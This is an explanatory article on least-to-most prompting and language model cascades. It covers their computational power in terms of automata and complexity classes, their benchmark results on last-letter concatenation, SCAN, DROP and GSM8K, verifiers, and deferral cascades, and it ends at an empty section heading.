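# Least-to-Most Prompting and Language Model Cascades: Do External Feedback Loops Extend What a Model Can Compute?

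## What is an external feedback loop, and what would it mean to extend what a model can compute?

Least-to-most prompting and language model cascades use several calls to a language model instead of one. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In least-to-most prompting, which Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model splits a hard question into easier ones and then answers them in order, while the earlier answers stay in the prompt (the text the model receives). A language model cascade, which David Dohan and colleagues described the same year, is a program that calls language models in steps and passes text from one call to the next. Both are external feedback loops, in which software outside the model processes the model's output and puts some of it into a later prompt.

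An external feedback loop changes the text a model receives but not its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour. This raises the question of whether a loop does more than bring out what the model could already do. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Dale Schuurmans (2023) asked whether adding such a loop to a language model "is merely useful, or fundamentally expands the range of computations" open to it. He concluded that it does expand the range, and proved that one existing model can run any algorithm once it has unlimited external memory. How much this settles depends on what "expands" means, and defining that takes some background on how models work and how computer scientists measure computing power.

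### A language model as a function

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at one time. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, treat a model with a window of N tokens as a function

T: Σ^N → Δ(Σ)

where Σ is the vocabulary, Σ^N is the set of all strings of N tokens, and Δ(Σ) is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. In words, a string of bounded length goes in, and out comes a probability for each token that might follow. (Padding tokens fill up any text shorter than N.)

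A decoding rule then picks one token from that distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so its output is deterministic, meaning the same prompt gives the same result every time. Chatbots often sample instead, picking tokens at random but favoring the more probable ones, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

Under greedy decoding, a model amounts to a table with one row for each possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 4,096 tokens, the size Schuurmans mentions as an example, the table has 50,000^4,096 rows, or roughly 10^19,247. The table is too large to write out, but it is finite, and it has no row for a text of 4,097 tokens.

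To get more than one token out of the model, the software appends each new token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. This is a kind of feedback, but it does not count as an external loop because every token goes back into the text in order and unaltered. The procedure works only while the whole text fits into the context window. Past that point, a rule outside the model has to decide which tokens the model receives at each step. Cui and colleagues call this rule context management.

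Few-shot prompting and chain of thought both work inside a single context window. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of questions with their answers before the new question, which tends to make the model's answer more accurate. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes into its context before it answers, so that later tokens can build on earlier ones. Google researchers showed in 2022 that asking for such steps let models solve problems that had seemed beyond them, as Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* recounts. But the number of steps usually grows with the problem. Adding two 20-digit numbers column by column takes twice as many steps as adding two 10-digit numbers, so with long enough numbers the written steps overflow any window of fixed size.

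### The simplest loop

Suppose the task is to find out whether a string of a million bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s, a property that computer scientists call its parity. The string does not fit into a window of 4,096 tokens. A short program can still get the answer out of the model:

1. The program builds a prompt that contains an instruction, the parity so far ("even" at the start) and the next bit of the string.
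2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns a short text such as "parity = odd".
3. It parses that text, which here means finding the pattern "parity =" and copying out the word that follows.
4. It stores the word, moves on to the next bit and builds a new prompt, unless the string has ended.

Computing parity this way is very inefficient because it takes one model call per bit, but the procedure has all the parts of an external loop. The model turns a prompt into an output. The controller, which papers also call a harness or a scaffold, is the program outside the model that builds each prompt, reads each output and decides what happens next. The memory is everything the system stores between calls, which here is the bit string, the current position in it and the word "even" or "odd". The active context is the text the model receives in one call, and it may be a tiny fraction of the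 memory.

This loop uses only four different prompts, since there are two possible parities and two possible bits. With greedy decoding, four checks are therefore enough to show that the model does its part correctly on strings of every length.

Schuurmans's loop is more general. Its memory is a dictionary of named entries, one of which, "op", holds the next prompt. In each cycle the controller fetches that prompt, fills its placeholders with other entries from memory, calls the model, and scans the output for assignments of the form name = "value", which it writes into memory. The cycle repeats until "op" contains the word "halt". Since an assignment can overwrite "op", the model's output determines which prompt comes next, whereas in the parity loop the controller fixes the order of the steps in advance.

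### Three meanings of "extend"

*Computability.* A loop could let a model compute a function that it could not compute before, no matter how much time or memory it had. This claim is meaningful only for functions whose inputs can be arbitrarily long. If no input is longer than a thousand symbols, a big enough table can hold every answer, so almost any device could compute the function in principle. For this reason, Cui and colleagues require a system to support inputs of unbounded length before they call it as powerful as a general-purpose computer.

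*Complexity.* A loop could also let a system compute more within a given budget of window, memory or time. The function may already have been computable without the loop, but the loop lets the system compute it with a smaller window or in fewer steps. These budgets are usually expressed as rates of growth, such as how fast the memory needed grows with the length of the input.

*Reliability.* Finally, a loop could help a model answer correctly more often. If, hypothetically, a model solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems on its own and 80% inside a loop, it would be more reliable inside the loop, but this would not show whether the loop let it compute any function it couldn't compute before.

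Computability and complexity concern what is possible in principle, and researchers study them mostly through proofs, whereas they test reliability through experiments. Better benchmark scores do not answer Schuurmans's question about which computations are possible, and a proof that a system can compute something does not show that anyone will get it to do so. Cui and colleagues make the second point about their own subject, noting that a computability result leaves open whether a model can learn the relevant solution or use it robustly. Such a result also leaves open how much computation the solution requires. A loop that uses one model call for each elementary step may be able to run every algorithm but need too many calls to be practical for nearly all of them.

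### Three machines

Computer scientists describe what a system can compute by comparing it with abstract machines. The machines relevant here all have a fixed, finite set of internal states, but differ in what additional memory they have.

A finite automaton has no memory other than its current state. It reads its input once, symbol by symbol, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. It can compute the parity of the number of 1s in a binary string of any length with two states, "even" and "odd", by switching states when it reads a 1 and staying in the same state when it reads a 0.

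A finite automaton cannot check whether brackets balance. The string (()()) balances and (() does not. Suppose an automaton with k states could tell such strings apart. Strings of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to k opening brackets give k + 1 inputs for only k states, so two different inputs, with i and j brackets, must leave the automaton in the same state. If we then add i closing brackets to both, the automaton must accept both strings or reject both, but only the first balances. The argument works for any finite number of states, so a larger automaton only moves the failure to longer strings.

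A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with an unbounded stack, can check whether brackets balance. It can access only the top of the stack. It adds a marker for every opening bracket and removes one for every closing bracket. The brackets balance if there is always a marker to remove when a closing bracket appears and the stack is empty at the end.

What defeats the pushdown automaton is comparing two strings of any length, that is, deciding whether an input has the form x#x, with the same string on both sides of a separator. A stack gives symbols back in reverse order. That is fine for checking x against its mirror image, but to check the first symbol of a second copy the machine would have to reach the bottom of the stack, and it loses everything above on the way down. (This is the intuition; the actual proof, which covers any cleverer use of the stack, is in the standard textbooks.)

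A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in the 1930s, replaces the stack with an unbounded tape of cells that it can read, write and move along. It follows a finite table of rules. Schuurmans writes a rule as f(q, σ) = (σ′, m, q′), meaning that in state q, with symbol σ in the current cell, the machine writes σ′, moves one cell left or right according to m, and enters state q′. To compare two strings, it marks the first symbol of the left one, stores that symbol in its state, moves right to the first unmarked symbol of the other string, checks whether it matches, marks it, and goes back for the next. Copying a string works the same way, with writing in place of checking. The state only has to hold one symbol at a time, so the number of states stays fixed as the strings grow.

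According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. A system is computationally universal, or Turing complete, if it can do the same given unlimited memory and time. No physical computer has unlimited memory, so calling a laptop universal is an idealisation, which assumes that the same processor would keep working however much storage was added. Claims about loops around language models rest on the same idealisation, with the model and its context window held fixed while the external memory grows.

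### Time and memory

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources a Turing machine needs as the input length n grows. Three classes come up in work on loops:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
- PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of tape, however long it takes.
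- EXPTIME contains those it can solve in a number of steps that is at most exponential in n, such as 2^n, or 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.

Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, since a machine that takes t steps can visit at most t + 1 cells. Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME. A machine with q states and k symbols that uses s cells of tape has at most q·s·k^s configurations. If it returns to one of them, it repeats itself forever, so a machine that halts must do so within q·s·k^s steps, which is exponential in s.

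P and EXPTIME are provably different. The proof goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965. It constructs a machine D that takes the description of a machine M as input, runs M on that description for an exponential number of steps, and gives the opposite answer. No polynomial-time machine can agree with D on every input, because on a long enough description of itself, such a machine finishes before D stops the simulation, and D gives the opposite answer.

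So at least one of the two steps, from P to PSPACE or from PSPACE to EXPTIME, must be a real increase. Most complexity theorists believe that both are, but neither has been proved. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the relationship between P and PSPACE as one of the central questions of the field.

The burst of AI-generated proofs in 2026 has not changed this. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the statement that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow judged that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Because NP lies between P and PSPACE, a proof that P differs from NP would also separate P from PSPACE, but Fortnow still listed P versus NP as open on 3 December (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*,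 2026). Despite its name, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October, concerned the time needed for a single problem in NP, the logic puzzle 3-SAT (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026), so refuting it does not affect the theorem about P and EXPTIME.

How firmly we can claim that a loop adds power depends on whether these separations have been proved. Suppose a model under some budget can solve exactly the problems in P. If adding a loop lets it solve all the problems in EXPTIME, the loop provably extends what the system can compute under that budget. If the loop takes it only to PSPACE, the gain depends on the assumption that P differs from PSPACE, which nearly everyone in the field believes but no one has proved.

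## How does least-to-most prompting work, and what did it improve?

Google researchers developed least-to-most prompting to fix a weakness in chain-of-thought prompting. A model given a few short worked examples usually solves new problems of the same size, but its accuracy drops when the problems take more steps than the examples. Researchers call the ability to solve problems harder than the examples easy-to-hard generalisation. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) had already shown the weakness on a new task, joining the last letters of words. The examples had two words each, and the models did worse on three or four words, although without written steps they failed on these longer lists altogether.

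Zhou, Schärli, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* and compared it with chain-of-thought prompting.

The name "least-to-most prompting" comes from educational psychology, where a prompt is a hint that a teacher gives a child. The teacher starts with the slightest help and adds more only if the child cannot do the task. *Using Non-Violent Discipline Tools* orders the help from a visual cue through words, gestures and demonstration to physical guidance. The computer method matches this only loosely, because the teacher keeps the task the same and increases the help, whereas least-to-most prompting orders the questions from the easiest subproblem to the full problem.

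### The two stages

Each stage has its own prompt. The decomposition prompt contains a few fixed examples of how to split a problem, followed by the new problem, and the model responds with a list of subproblems. The solving prompt contains fixed examples of solved problems, the subproblems answered so far with the model's answers, and the next subproblem. The software sends this prompt once for each subproblem, adding the previous question and answer each time. The original problem comes last, so the model's last answer is the final answer.

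### From "think, machine, learning" to "keg"

In the last-letter task, the input is a list of words and the correct output is the string of their last letters. For "think, machine, learning" that is "keg". Zhou and colleagues used this list as a worked example inside their prompts, so the model did not have to solve it in the tests, but it is short enough to follow call by call:

1. The controller sends the decomposition prompt with the list at the end. The model returns the shorter list "think, machine" and then the full list "think, machine, learning".
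2. The controller sends the solving prompt with "think, machine" at the end. The model writes that the last letter of "think" is "k", that the last letter of "machine" is "e", and that joining them gives "ke".
3. The controller adds this answer to the prompt and puts "think, machine, learning" after it. The model writes that "think, machine" gives "ke", that the last letter of "learning" is "g", and that joining "ke" and "g" gives "keg".

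Call 2 is the base case, the smallest version of the problem, which the model solves from scratch. Call 3 is a recursive step, which uses the known answer for a shorter list to solve a list with one more word. If the list had a fourth word, "reasoning", another call would join "keg" and "g" into "kegg". A list of n words therefore takes one decomposition call and n − 1 solving calls.

The matching chain-of-thought prompt contains the same two lists as examples, but its solution for the longer one gives the last letters "k", "e" and "g" and joins all three at once, without using the earlier result "ke". A model that follows this pattern on twelve words has to join twelve letters at once, and it tends to make mistakes at this step. The paper prints five failed chain-of-thought answers, and in all five the model found every last letter correctly but joined them wrongly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards,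 solemn", it listed "n", "e", "s" and "n", but then wrote "ness".

The controller in least-to-most prompting only splits the model's list into subproblems, sends them to the model in order, appends each answer to the prompt, and stops when the list runs out. It does not check the answers or decide what to ask next. The model sets the number of steps in its first call, before it solves any of the subproblems.

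As a result, the loop has no way to recover from a mistake. In one run, the model correctly reached "yett" after four words, then joined "yett" and "r" into "yettar". The extra "a" stayed in every later answer, so the run ended with "yettarely" instead of "yettrely".

The prompt also keeps every earlier sublist, each one word longer than the last, so its length grows roughly with the square of the number of words. Like a written chain of thought, it eventually overflows any fixed context window, which limits what the method can compute in principle.

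### Longer lists

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues drew random words from a list of 9,694 common English words and built 500 lists at each of five lengths, from 4 to 12 words. The model was code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned for writing code. Both methods used two examples, a two-word list and a three-word list. When prompted without intermediate steps, the model got every test list wrong.

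| Words in the list | Chain of thought, lists correct | Least-to-most, lists correct | Chain of thought, implied accuracy per join | Least-to-most, implied accuracy per join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% | 0.944 | 0.980 |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% | 0.929 | 0.976 |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% | 0.903 | 0.971 |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% | 0.901 | 0.973 |

The last two columns come from a rough calculation, not from the paper. The calculation assumes that a list of n words takes n − 1 joins, that every join is equally likely to succeed, and that errors are independent. If each join succeeds with probability p, the whole list is correct with probability p^(n−1), so p is the (n−1)th root of the measured accuracy. For least-to-most prompting at 12 words, p is the 11th root of 0.740, or about 0.973.

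Longer lists lower the accuracy of both methods because they give more chances to fail, but chain of thought also got worse at each join. Between four-word and 12-word lists, its implied error rate per join rose from 5.6% to 9.9%, while least-to-most prompting's rose only from 2.0% to 2.7%. If chain of thought had kept its four-word accuracy per join, it would have solved about 53% of the 12-word lists instead of 31.8%.

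That explains about half of the gap at 12 words. The rest was already present at four words, but four-word lists were also longer than any in the examples, and chain of thought was essentially perfect on lists as short as the examples. So the loop mainly kept each step from getting harder as the list grew.

The assumptions are crude. A chain-of-thought answer has one big join at the end, so its figure is better read as accuracy per additional word. The errors in least-to-most prompting are also not spread evenly. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 random failures at four words and 20 at twelve. In 7 of the 20 at four words, the model treated the opening pair of words as a recursive step, although there was no earlier answer to build on. For "upper, unexpectedly" it wrote that "upper" gives "er", and ended with "ery" instead of "ry". This mistake can happen only once per list, and it disappeared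 from the samples when the prompt had four examples instead of two. At twelve words, 19 of the 20 failures involved a wrong join, where the model dropped or added a letter.

A longer chain-of-thought prompt closed little of the gap. With eight examples (573 tokens), it reached 38.4% at 12 words, while a 123-token least-to-most prompt reached 74.0%.

The older, weaker code-davinci-001 gained almost nothing from least-to-most prompting, solving 19.6% of the four-word lists and 0.1% of the 12-word lists. The success rates of the steps multiply, so a model that fails at two joins in five will almost never complete the eleven needed for a 12-word list.

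Later work has supported the diagnosis of chain of thought. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), whose tests included last-letter concatenation, concluded that chain of thought works only when the model can match the problem to the example in a straightforward way.

### Translating commands: SCAN

The most striking result came from SCAN, a benchmark that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). SCAN tests compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. The task is to translate commands, written with a vocabulary of about 20 words, into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK.

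In its length split, the test commands need longer action sequences than any of the training commands. Ordinary neural networks did very badly on it. The convolutional networks in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) scored close to 0%, because what they had learned about positions did not carry over to longer sequences.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 8 examples of how to split commands and 14 examples of how to translate them. The model splits "look around right thrice and walk twice", for example, into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates these in order, then translates the whole command. "Look right" means turning right and looking, "around" repeats that four times, and "thrice" repeats the result three times.

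The model wrote its answer in Python notation, here `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3 + "WALK" * 2`. This notation kept the prompts within the model's input limit of about 2,000 tokens. A script then expanded the expression into the full sequence of 26 actions.

On the length split, least-to-most prompting with code-davinci-002 translated 99.7% of the commands correctly, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7% for prompting without intermediate steps. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 translation examples, so the difference came from splitting the commands and solving the parts in order.

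The script does not explain the gap either, because the chain-of-thought runs used the same notation. The model could also expand the expressions itself with a separate prompt, and it was 99.7% accurate on a sample of 1,000.

The model failed on 13 commands in the whole test set. In 6 of them it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", for instance by repeating something 9 times instead of 12. In the other 7 it treated "after" as "and", which puts the two halves of the command in the wrong order.

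The abstract contrasts the 14 examples with specialised systems that train on more than 15,000. This comparison is somewhat generous to the method, because the researchers chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of all SCAN commands and added another 8 to show decomposition. In effect, people who knew the grammar wrote it into the prompt, and the model had to apply it consistently to longer commands. Even so, chain-of-thought prompting with the same translation examples mostly failed at this.

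### Reading passages and word problems

DROP is a benchmark of questions about passages of text, and the researchers used only the questions with numerical answers. Least-to-most prompting used two separate prompts, as in the last-letter task. It answered 73.42% of the questions about American football correctly, compared with 59.56% for chain of thought. On the other passages, least-to-most prompting scored 82.45% and chain of thought scored 74.77%.

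One passage gave the sizes of several religious groups, and the question was how many more Mormons there were than Muslims. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model mistook the number of Jewish adherents, 25,000, for the number of Muslims. With least-to-most prompting, it looked up each number in a separate call, found 93,000 Mormons and 12,000 Muslims, and subtracted correctly.

Most of the remaining errors came from solving the subproblems. In a random sample of 20 failures, the model answered a sensible subquestion wrongly in 13 and decomposed the problem badly in 4. In the other 3, the benchmark's own answer was wrong.

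The gains were much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The researchers gave each method one two-step worked example and broke down the results by the number of steps each problem needs.

| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.68% | 74.53% |
| 3 | 67.29% | 68.91% |
| 4 | 59.39% | 59.73% |
| 5 or more | 39.07% | 45.23% |
| All problems | 60.87% | 62.39% |

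Least-to-most prompting helped only on longer problems, and the improvement was clear only on those with five or more steps. One would expect this from a method for easy-to-hard generalisation.

However, this version has no external loop. The model writes the list of subproblems and all the solutions in a single pass. The software then makes one fixed request, which adds "The answer is:" to the model's reply to get the final number. The six-point gain on long problems therefore supports planning before solving, but it doesn't test whether feeding answers back through a controller helps.

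The researchers also tried a version with separate prompts for the two stages and several examples from the GSM8K training set. It scored 68.01%, while chain of thought with equally careful examples scored 68.61%. They attributed the lack of a gain to the test, since most of its questions needed no more steps than the new examples did.

Decomposition was the bottleneck on GSM8K. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the subproblems by hand, the model could solve almost every problem it had previously got wrong. This did not surprise them, because breaking a math problem into solvable parts more or less solves it. Last-letter concatenation problems and SCAN commands, by contrast, split in an obvious way.

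Decomposition examples also transferred poorly between subjects. A prompt that shows how to split word problems does not help a model split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

### Other decomposition methods from 2022

Several groups worked on similar methods at about the same time. In *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (2022), the model asks one subquestion, answers it, and then asks the next, instead of listing them all in advance. Each answer can therefore affect the steps after it. Each step can also have its own examples.

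Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, adapted least-to-most prompting to more realistic language. Their task was to translate English sentences into formal expressions such as database queries, and they identified three obstacles that SCAN does not have:

- Splitting a real sentence requires grammatical analysis.
- The vocabulary is too large for one prompt to cover.
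- The translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the sentence. "Art director" may refer to someone's occupation in one question and to having art-directed a particular work in another.

In their version, the model first parses the sentence through a series of prompts. A program then picks relevant examples for that sentence from a pool, which held 1,000 examples for the CFQ benchmark. Finally, the model translates complete sentences of increasing complexity, so that each phrase keeps its context. Using only about 1% of the training data, this method reached 95.0% accuracy on CFQ, compared with 90.9% for the previous best system. It reached 99.2% on a second benchmark, COGS.

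On a sample of 500 CFQ questions, chain of thought scored 87.2% and the new method 94.4%. The gap is much smaller than on SCAN, although chain of thought benefited here from a majority vote over 16 sampled answers.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each kind of subtask its own handler, which may be a prompt, a search engine or ordinary code. A decomposer prompt produces one subquestion at a time, and a controller sends it to the right handler. Because a handler can call the decomposer again, the method can be recursive. To reverse a list, it splits the list in half, reverses each half, and joins them in the opposite order. Any piece of three items or fewer goes to a chain-of-thought prompt, which is reliable at that size.

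This let a weaker model reverse lists longer than those in its examples. The plain chain-of-thought prompt did not generalise to longer lists at all, and writing out the entire recursive procedure as one chain of thought also failed because the text became too long and convoluted.

Khot and colleagues also tested a harder version of the last-letter task, in which the model joins the letters at a given position in each word. Their method stayed close to 100% accuracy on lists of four and five words, ahead of both chain of thought and least-to-most prompting. They noted two drawbacks of least-to-most prompting: the model has to identify all the subproblems at once, and it has to find the relevant earlier answers in a growing prompt. In their design, the controller passes each handler only the information it needs, which moves part of the work from the model into code.

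Easy-to-hard generalisation remains a problem. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training a model on easy problems helps less as the difficulty gap between training and test problems widens. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trained models to evaluate expressions with either a single long chain of thought or recursive calls. Both were nearly perfect on problems of the size they had trained on. On longer problems, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell sharply, while the recursive model's accuracy dropped only on the very longest ones, where some individual calls were longer than any in training.

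## What is a language model cascade?

In 2022 researchers published many methods that, like least-to-most prompting, ask a model for several pieces of text and combine them. Each method had its own diagrams and vocabulary. Dohan, Xu and colleagues proposed a common notation in *Language Model Cascades* (2022). They define a cascade as a probabilistic program in which some variables are strings sampled from a language model.

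*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) explains that a probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two extra operations. It can sample, or draw a value at random, and observe, or require that a value turn out a certain way. For example, a program might toss two coins, observe that at least one landed heads, and return whether both did. The answer is "yes" with probability 1/3, because three of the four equally likely outcomes fit the observation and only one of those has two heads. In a cascade, calls to a language model replace the coin tosses.

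### Question, thought and answer

A small cascade has three string variables: a question Q, a thought T (the chain of thought) and an answer A. The model reads the question and writes a thought, then reads both and writes an answer. The probability of a particular thought and answer is

p(A, T | Q) = p(T | Q) · p(A | T, Q)

Here p(T | Q) is the probability that the model writes T when its prompt contains Q, and p(A | T, Q) is the probability that it then writes A. A user usually cares only about the answer, whichever thought led to it. The probability of the answer is a sum over all thoughts:

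p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(T | Q) · p(A | T, Q)

No computer can work out this sum term by term. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible thoughts of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need its own run of the model.

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting uses a single thought, ideally the most probable one, instead of summing over all possible thoughts. This can give the wrong answer even when the right answer has the highest total probability. Suppose the right answer is 18 and the model could write only three thoughts. One has probability 0.4 and leads to 26, and the other two have probability 0.3 each and lead to 18. The most probable thought gives 26, but 18 has a total probability of 0.6.

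*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which estimates the sum by sampling. The software runs the same prompt many times, ignores the thoughts and returns the most common answer. Probable thoughts turn up more often, so the share of runs that end in a given answer approximates p(A | Q). With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Taking the most common answer only works if answers are short enough to match exactly, as numbers are.

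Self-consistency is a cascade, but it is not an external feedback loop, because the runs are independent and no output enters a later prompt.

### Loops in the notation

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) does use a loop, designed for logic questions that come with a list of facts. In the selection step, the model reads the question and the list and picks the facts it needs, such as "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice". In the inference step, it reads only those facts, without the question, and derives a new one, "Emily is afraid of mice". The program adds this to the list and starts the next cycle. On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters more than doubled its score with this method and beat a 280-billion-parameter model that answered directly.

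The original program stopped after a fixed number of cycles. Dohan and colleagues rewrote it to sample a "stop" variable from the model after each cycle and end the loop if the value is "yes", or after a maximum number of cycles. The number of variables therefore depends on what the model writes. This is why they use programs instead of a fixed diagram of variables and arrows, which has the same number of variables every time.

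Least-to-most prompting is not among their examples, but it fits the notation easily. The following pseudocode is an illustration and comes from neither paper:

```
def least_to_most(question):
    plan = sample("plan", question)
    solved = []
    for subproblem in split(plan):
        answer = sample("answer", solved, subproblem)
        solved.append((subproblem, answer))
    return answer
```

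Each `sample` builds a prompt from the fixed examples and the listed values, then calls the model. `split` is ordinary code that turns the plan into a list of subproblems, with the original question last. The notation makes it easy to see two remedies for uncorrected mistakes like the one in "yettar". One can run the whole program several times and take a vote, or check each answer before the next step.

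### Verifiers

Checks are where observing comes in. A verifier is a model that judges whether the reasoning so far is valid. Its verdict after step t is a variable V_t, which is 1 if the verifier accepts the reasoning. The program observes that every verdict is 1. For N steps, the probability of an answer is then

p(A | Q, V_1 = … = V_N = 1) ∝ Σ over T_1…T_N of [ Π_t p(T_t | T_1…T_{t−1}, Q) · p(V_t = 1 | T_1…T_t, Q) ] · p(A | T_1…T_N, Q)

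The formula adds up a weight for every possible chain of N thoughts. At each step, the model has some probability of writing that thought, given the earlier ones, and the verifier has some probability of accepting the chain up to that point. A chain's weight is the product of these probabilities over all N steps, times the probability that the complete chain leads to answer A. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the totals for the different answers still need rescaling to sum to 1.

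The simplest way to estimate this is rejection sampling, which runs the program many times and discards any run that fails a check. This wastes more runs as the number of steps grows. If each step passes its check 80% of the time, only about 11% of ten-step runs survive, and about 1% of twenty-step runs. Dohan and colleagues called efficient inference the core technical challenge and tested nothing beyond rejection sampling.

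Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026) tested better methods in *PPDL*, named after a language they built for programs that call models and tools. They describe the language as the first probabilistic programming language for such programs, although Dohan and colleagues had embedded one in Python four years earlier. Each check in a PPDL program scores the run. Importance sampling lets all the runs finish and weights their results by score. Sequential Monte Carlo compares the runs at every check, drops low-scoring ones and continues from copies of high-scoring ones.

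In one example, five runs each wrote a function for a sequence of numbers. Four used a wrong formula, and three of those wrote the same code, so a majority vote would have chosen a wrong function. Importance sampling gave the one correct function a probability above 99.9%.

In a harder test, the open model gpt-oss-120b tried to prove 244 mathematics problems in the proof checker Rocq, with a budget of a million tokens for each. It proved about 73 with a single run that kept repairing its own proof, 88 with 40 independent runs, and 95 with 40 runs under sequential Monte Carlo. Results on ordinary benchmarks were mixed. Mandel and colleagues caution that the quality of the checks guiding the search limits how well it can work.

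### Missing thoughts and outside tools

Training sets often contain questions and answers but no thoughts. The Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), has a model write a thought and an answer for each question, and keeps the thoughts that end in the correct answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a thought that leads to it. The researchers then train the original model on the collected thoughts and repeat the process with the improved version.

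With STaR, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger trained directly on answers. Dohan and colleagues interpret STaR as a form of expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between guessing the missing variables and refitting the model to those guesses. STaR's feedback loop is not external, because the feedback changes the model's weights.

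A cascade needs no extra mechanism for tool use. A line of the program calls a calculator or a web browser, and later prompts can include the result like any other value.

### The paper's one experiment

The only experiment in the paper used the game Twenty Questions. One copy of Google's LaMDA 137B played Alice, who knew a concept such as "apple", and another played Bob, who had to guess it with ten yes-or-no questions instead of the usual twenty. The program passed the growing conversation back and forth, replaced the concept's name in Alice's replies so that she could not give it away, and rejected any run in which Bob failed to ask a question.

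The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts and reported that the model solved 29% of the tasks. Their appendix lists 11 solved concepts (27.5%), including "apple", "dinosaur" and "love". "Global poverty" and "phase transition" are among the failures. The paper does not state how many of the 50 conversations had to succeed for a concept to count as solved. It also has no comparison with a simpler method, so the 29% figure does not show that the cascade helped. It is a workshop position paper that proposes a framework and evaluates very little.

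Writing a method as a program lets developers inspect each intermediate string, a practical advantage that the experiment did not test. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used these strings to find and refine the steps that failed. They raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on the task of describing the placebo in a medical trial.

### Deferral cascades

"Cascade" has a different meaning in a second paper with the main title *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, a small model answers every query, and a program sends the query to a larger model only if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. This design, called a deferral cascade, is meant to save money.

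If the small model costs c₁ per query, the large one costs c₂, and the program defers a fraction D of the queries to the large model, the average cost per query is c₁ + D·c₂. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and the program defers 20% of queries, the average cost is 30% of the cost of sending every query to the large model alone.

The hard part is measuring the small model's confidence. An obvious measure is the probability it gave its own answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. This penalises long answers. If every token has probability 0.95, a five-token answer scores 0.77 and a twenty-token answer 0.36. Averaging over tokens tends to overcorrect, and it can hide one very doubtful word in an otherwise predictable sentence. Gupta and colleagues got better results by training a rule on the spread of token probabilities.

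The cascade in *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), cascades for educational scoring cut costs by 49% to 81%, depending on the model family, with little loss of agreement.

Cascades of more than two models add little, however. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found that two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on five benchmarks, while allowing more models added at most 0.43 points. One reason is that a low confidence score often means the query is hard for every model, so escalating it to larger models adds cost without correcting the answer.

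A deferral cascade is not a feedback loop, because the program uses the small model's answer only to decide whether to send the original query to the larger model. The user therefore receives an answer that one model produced without help from the others.

Passing the small model's answer along would not remove the limit on input length. If a system makes at most k calls, each with a window of N tokens, its models can read at most k·N tokens in total. The system cannot compute the parity of a longer bit string unless the surrounding program does part of the computation. The parity loop makes one call per bit, so its number of calls grows with the input.

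In Dohan and colleagues' notation, a deferral cascade is a program with an `if` statement. Gupta and colleagues cite the Dohan paper among earlier work on cascades, which makes the two meanings of "cascade" easy to confuse.

### Control flow and recursion

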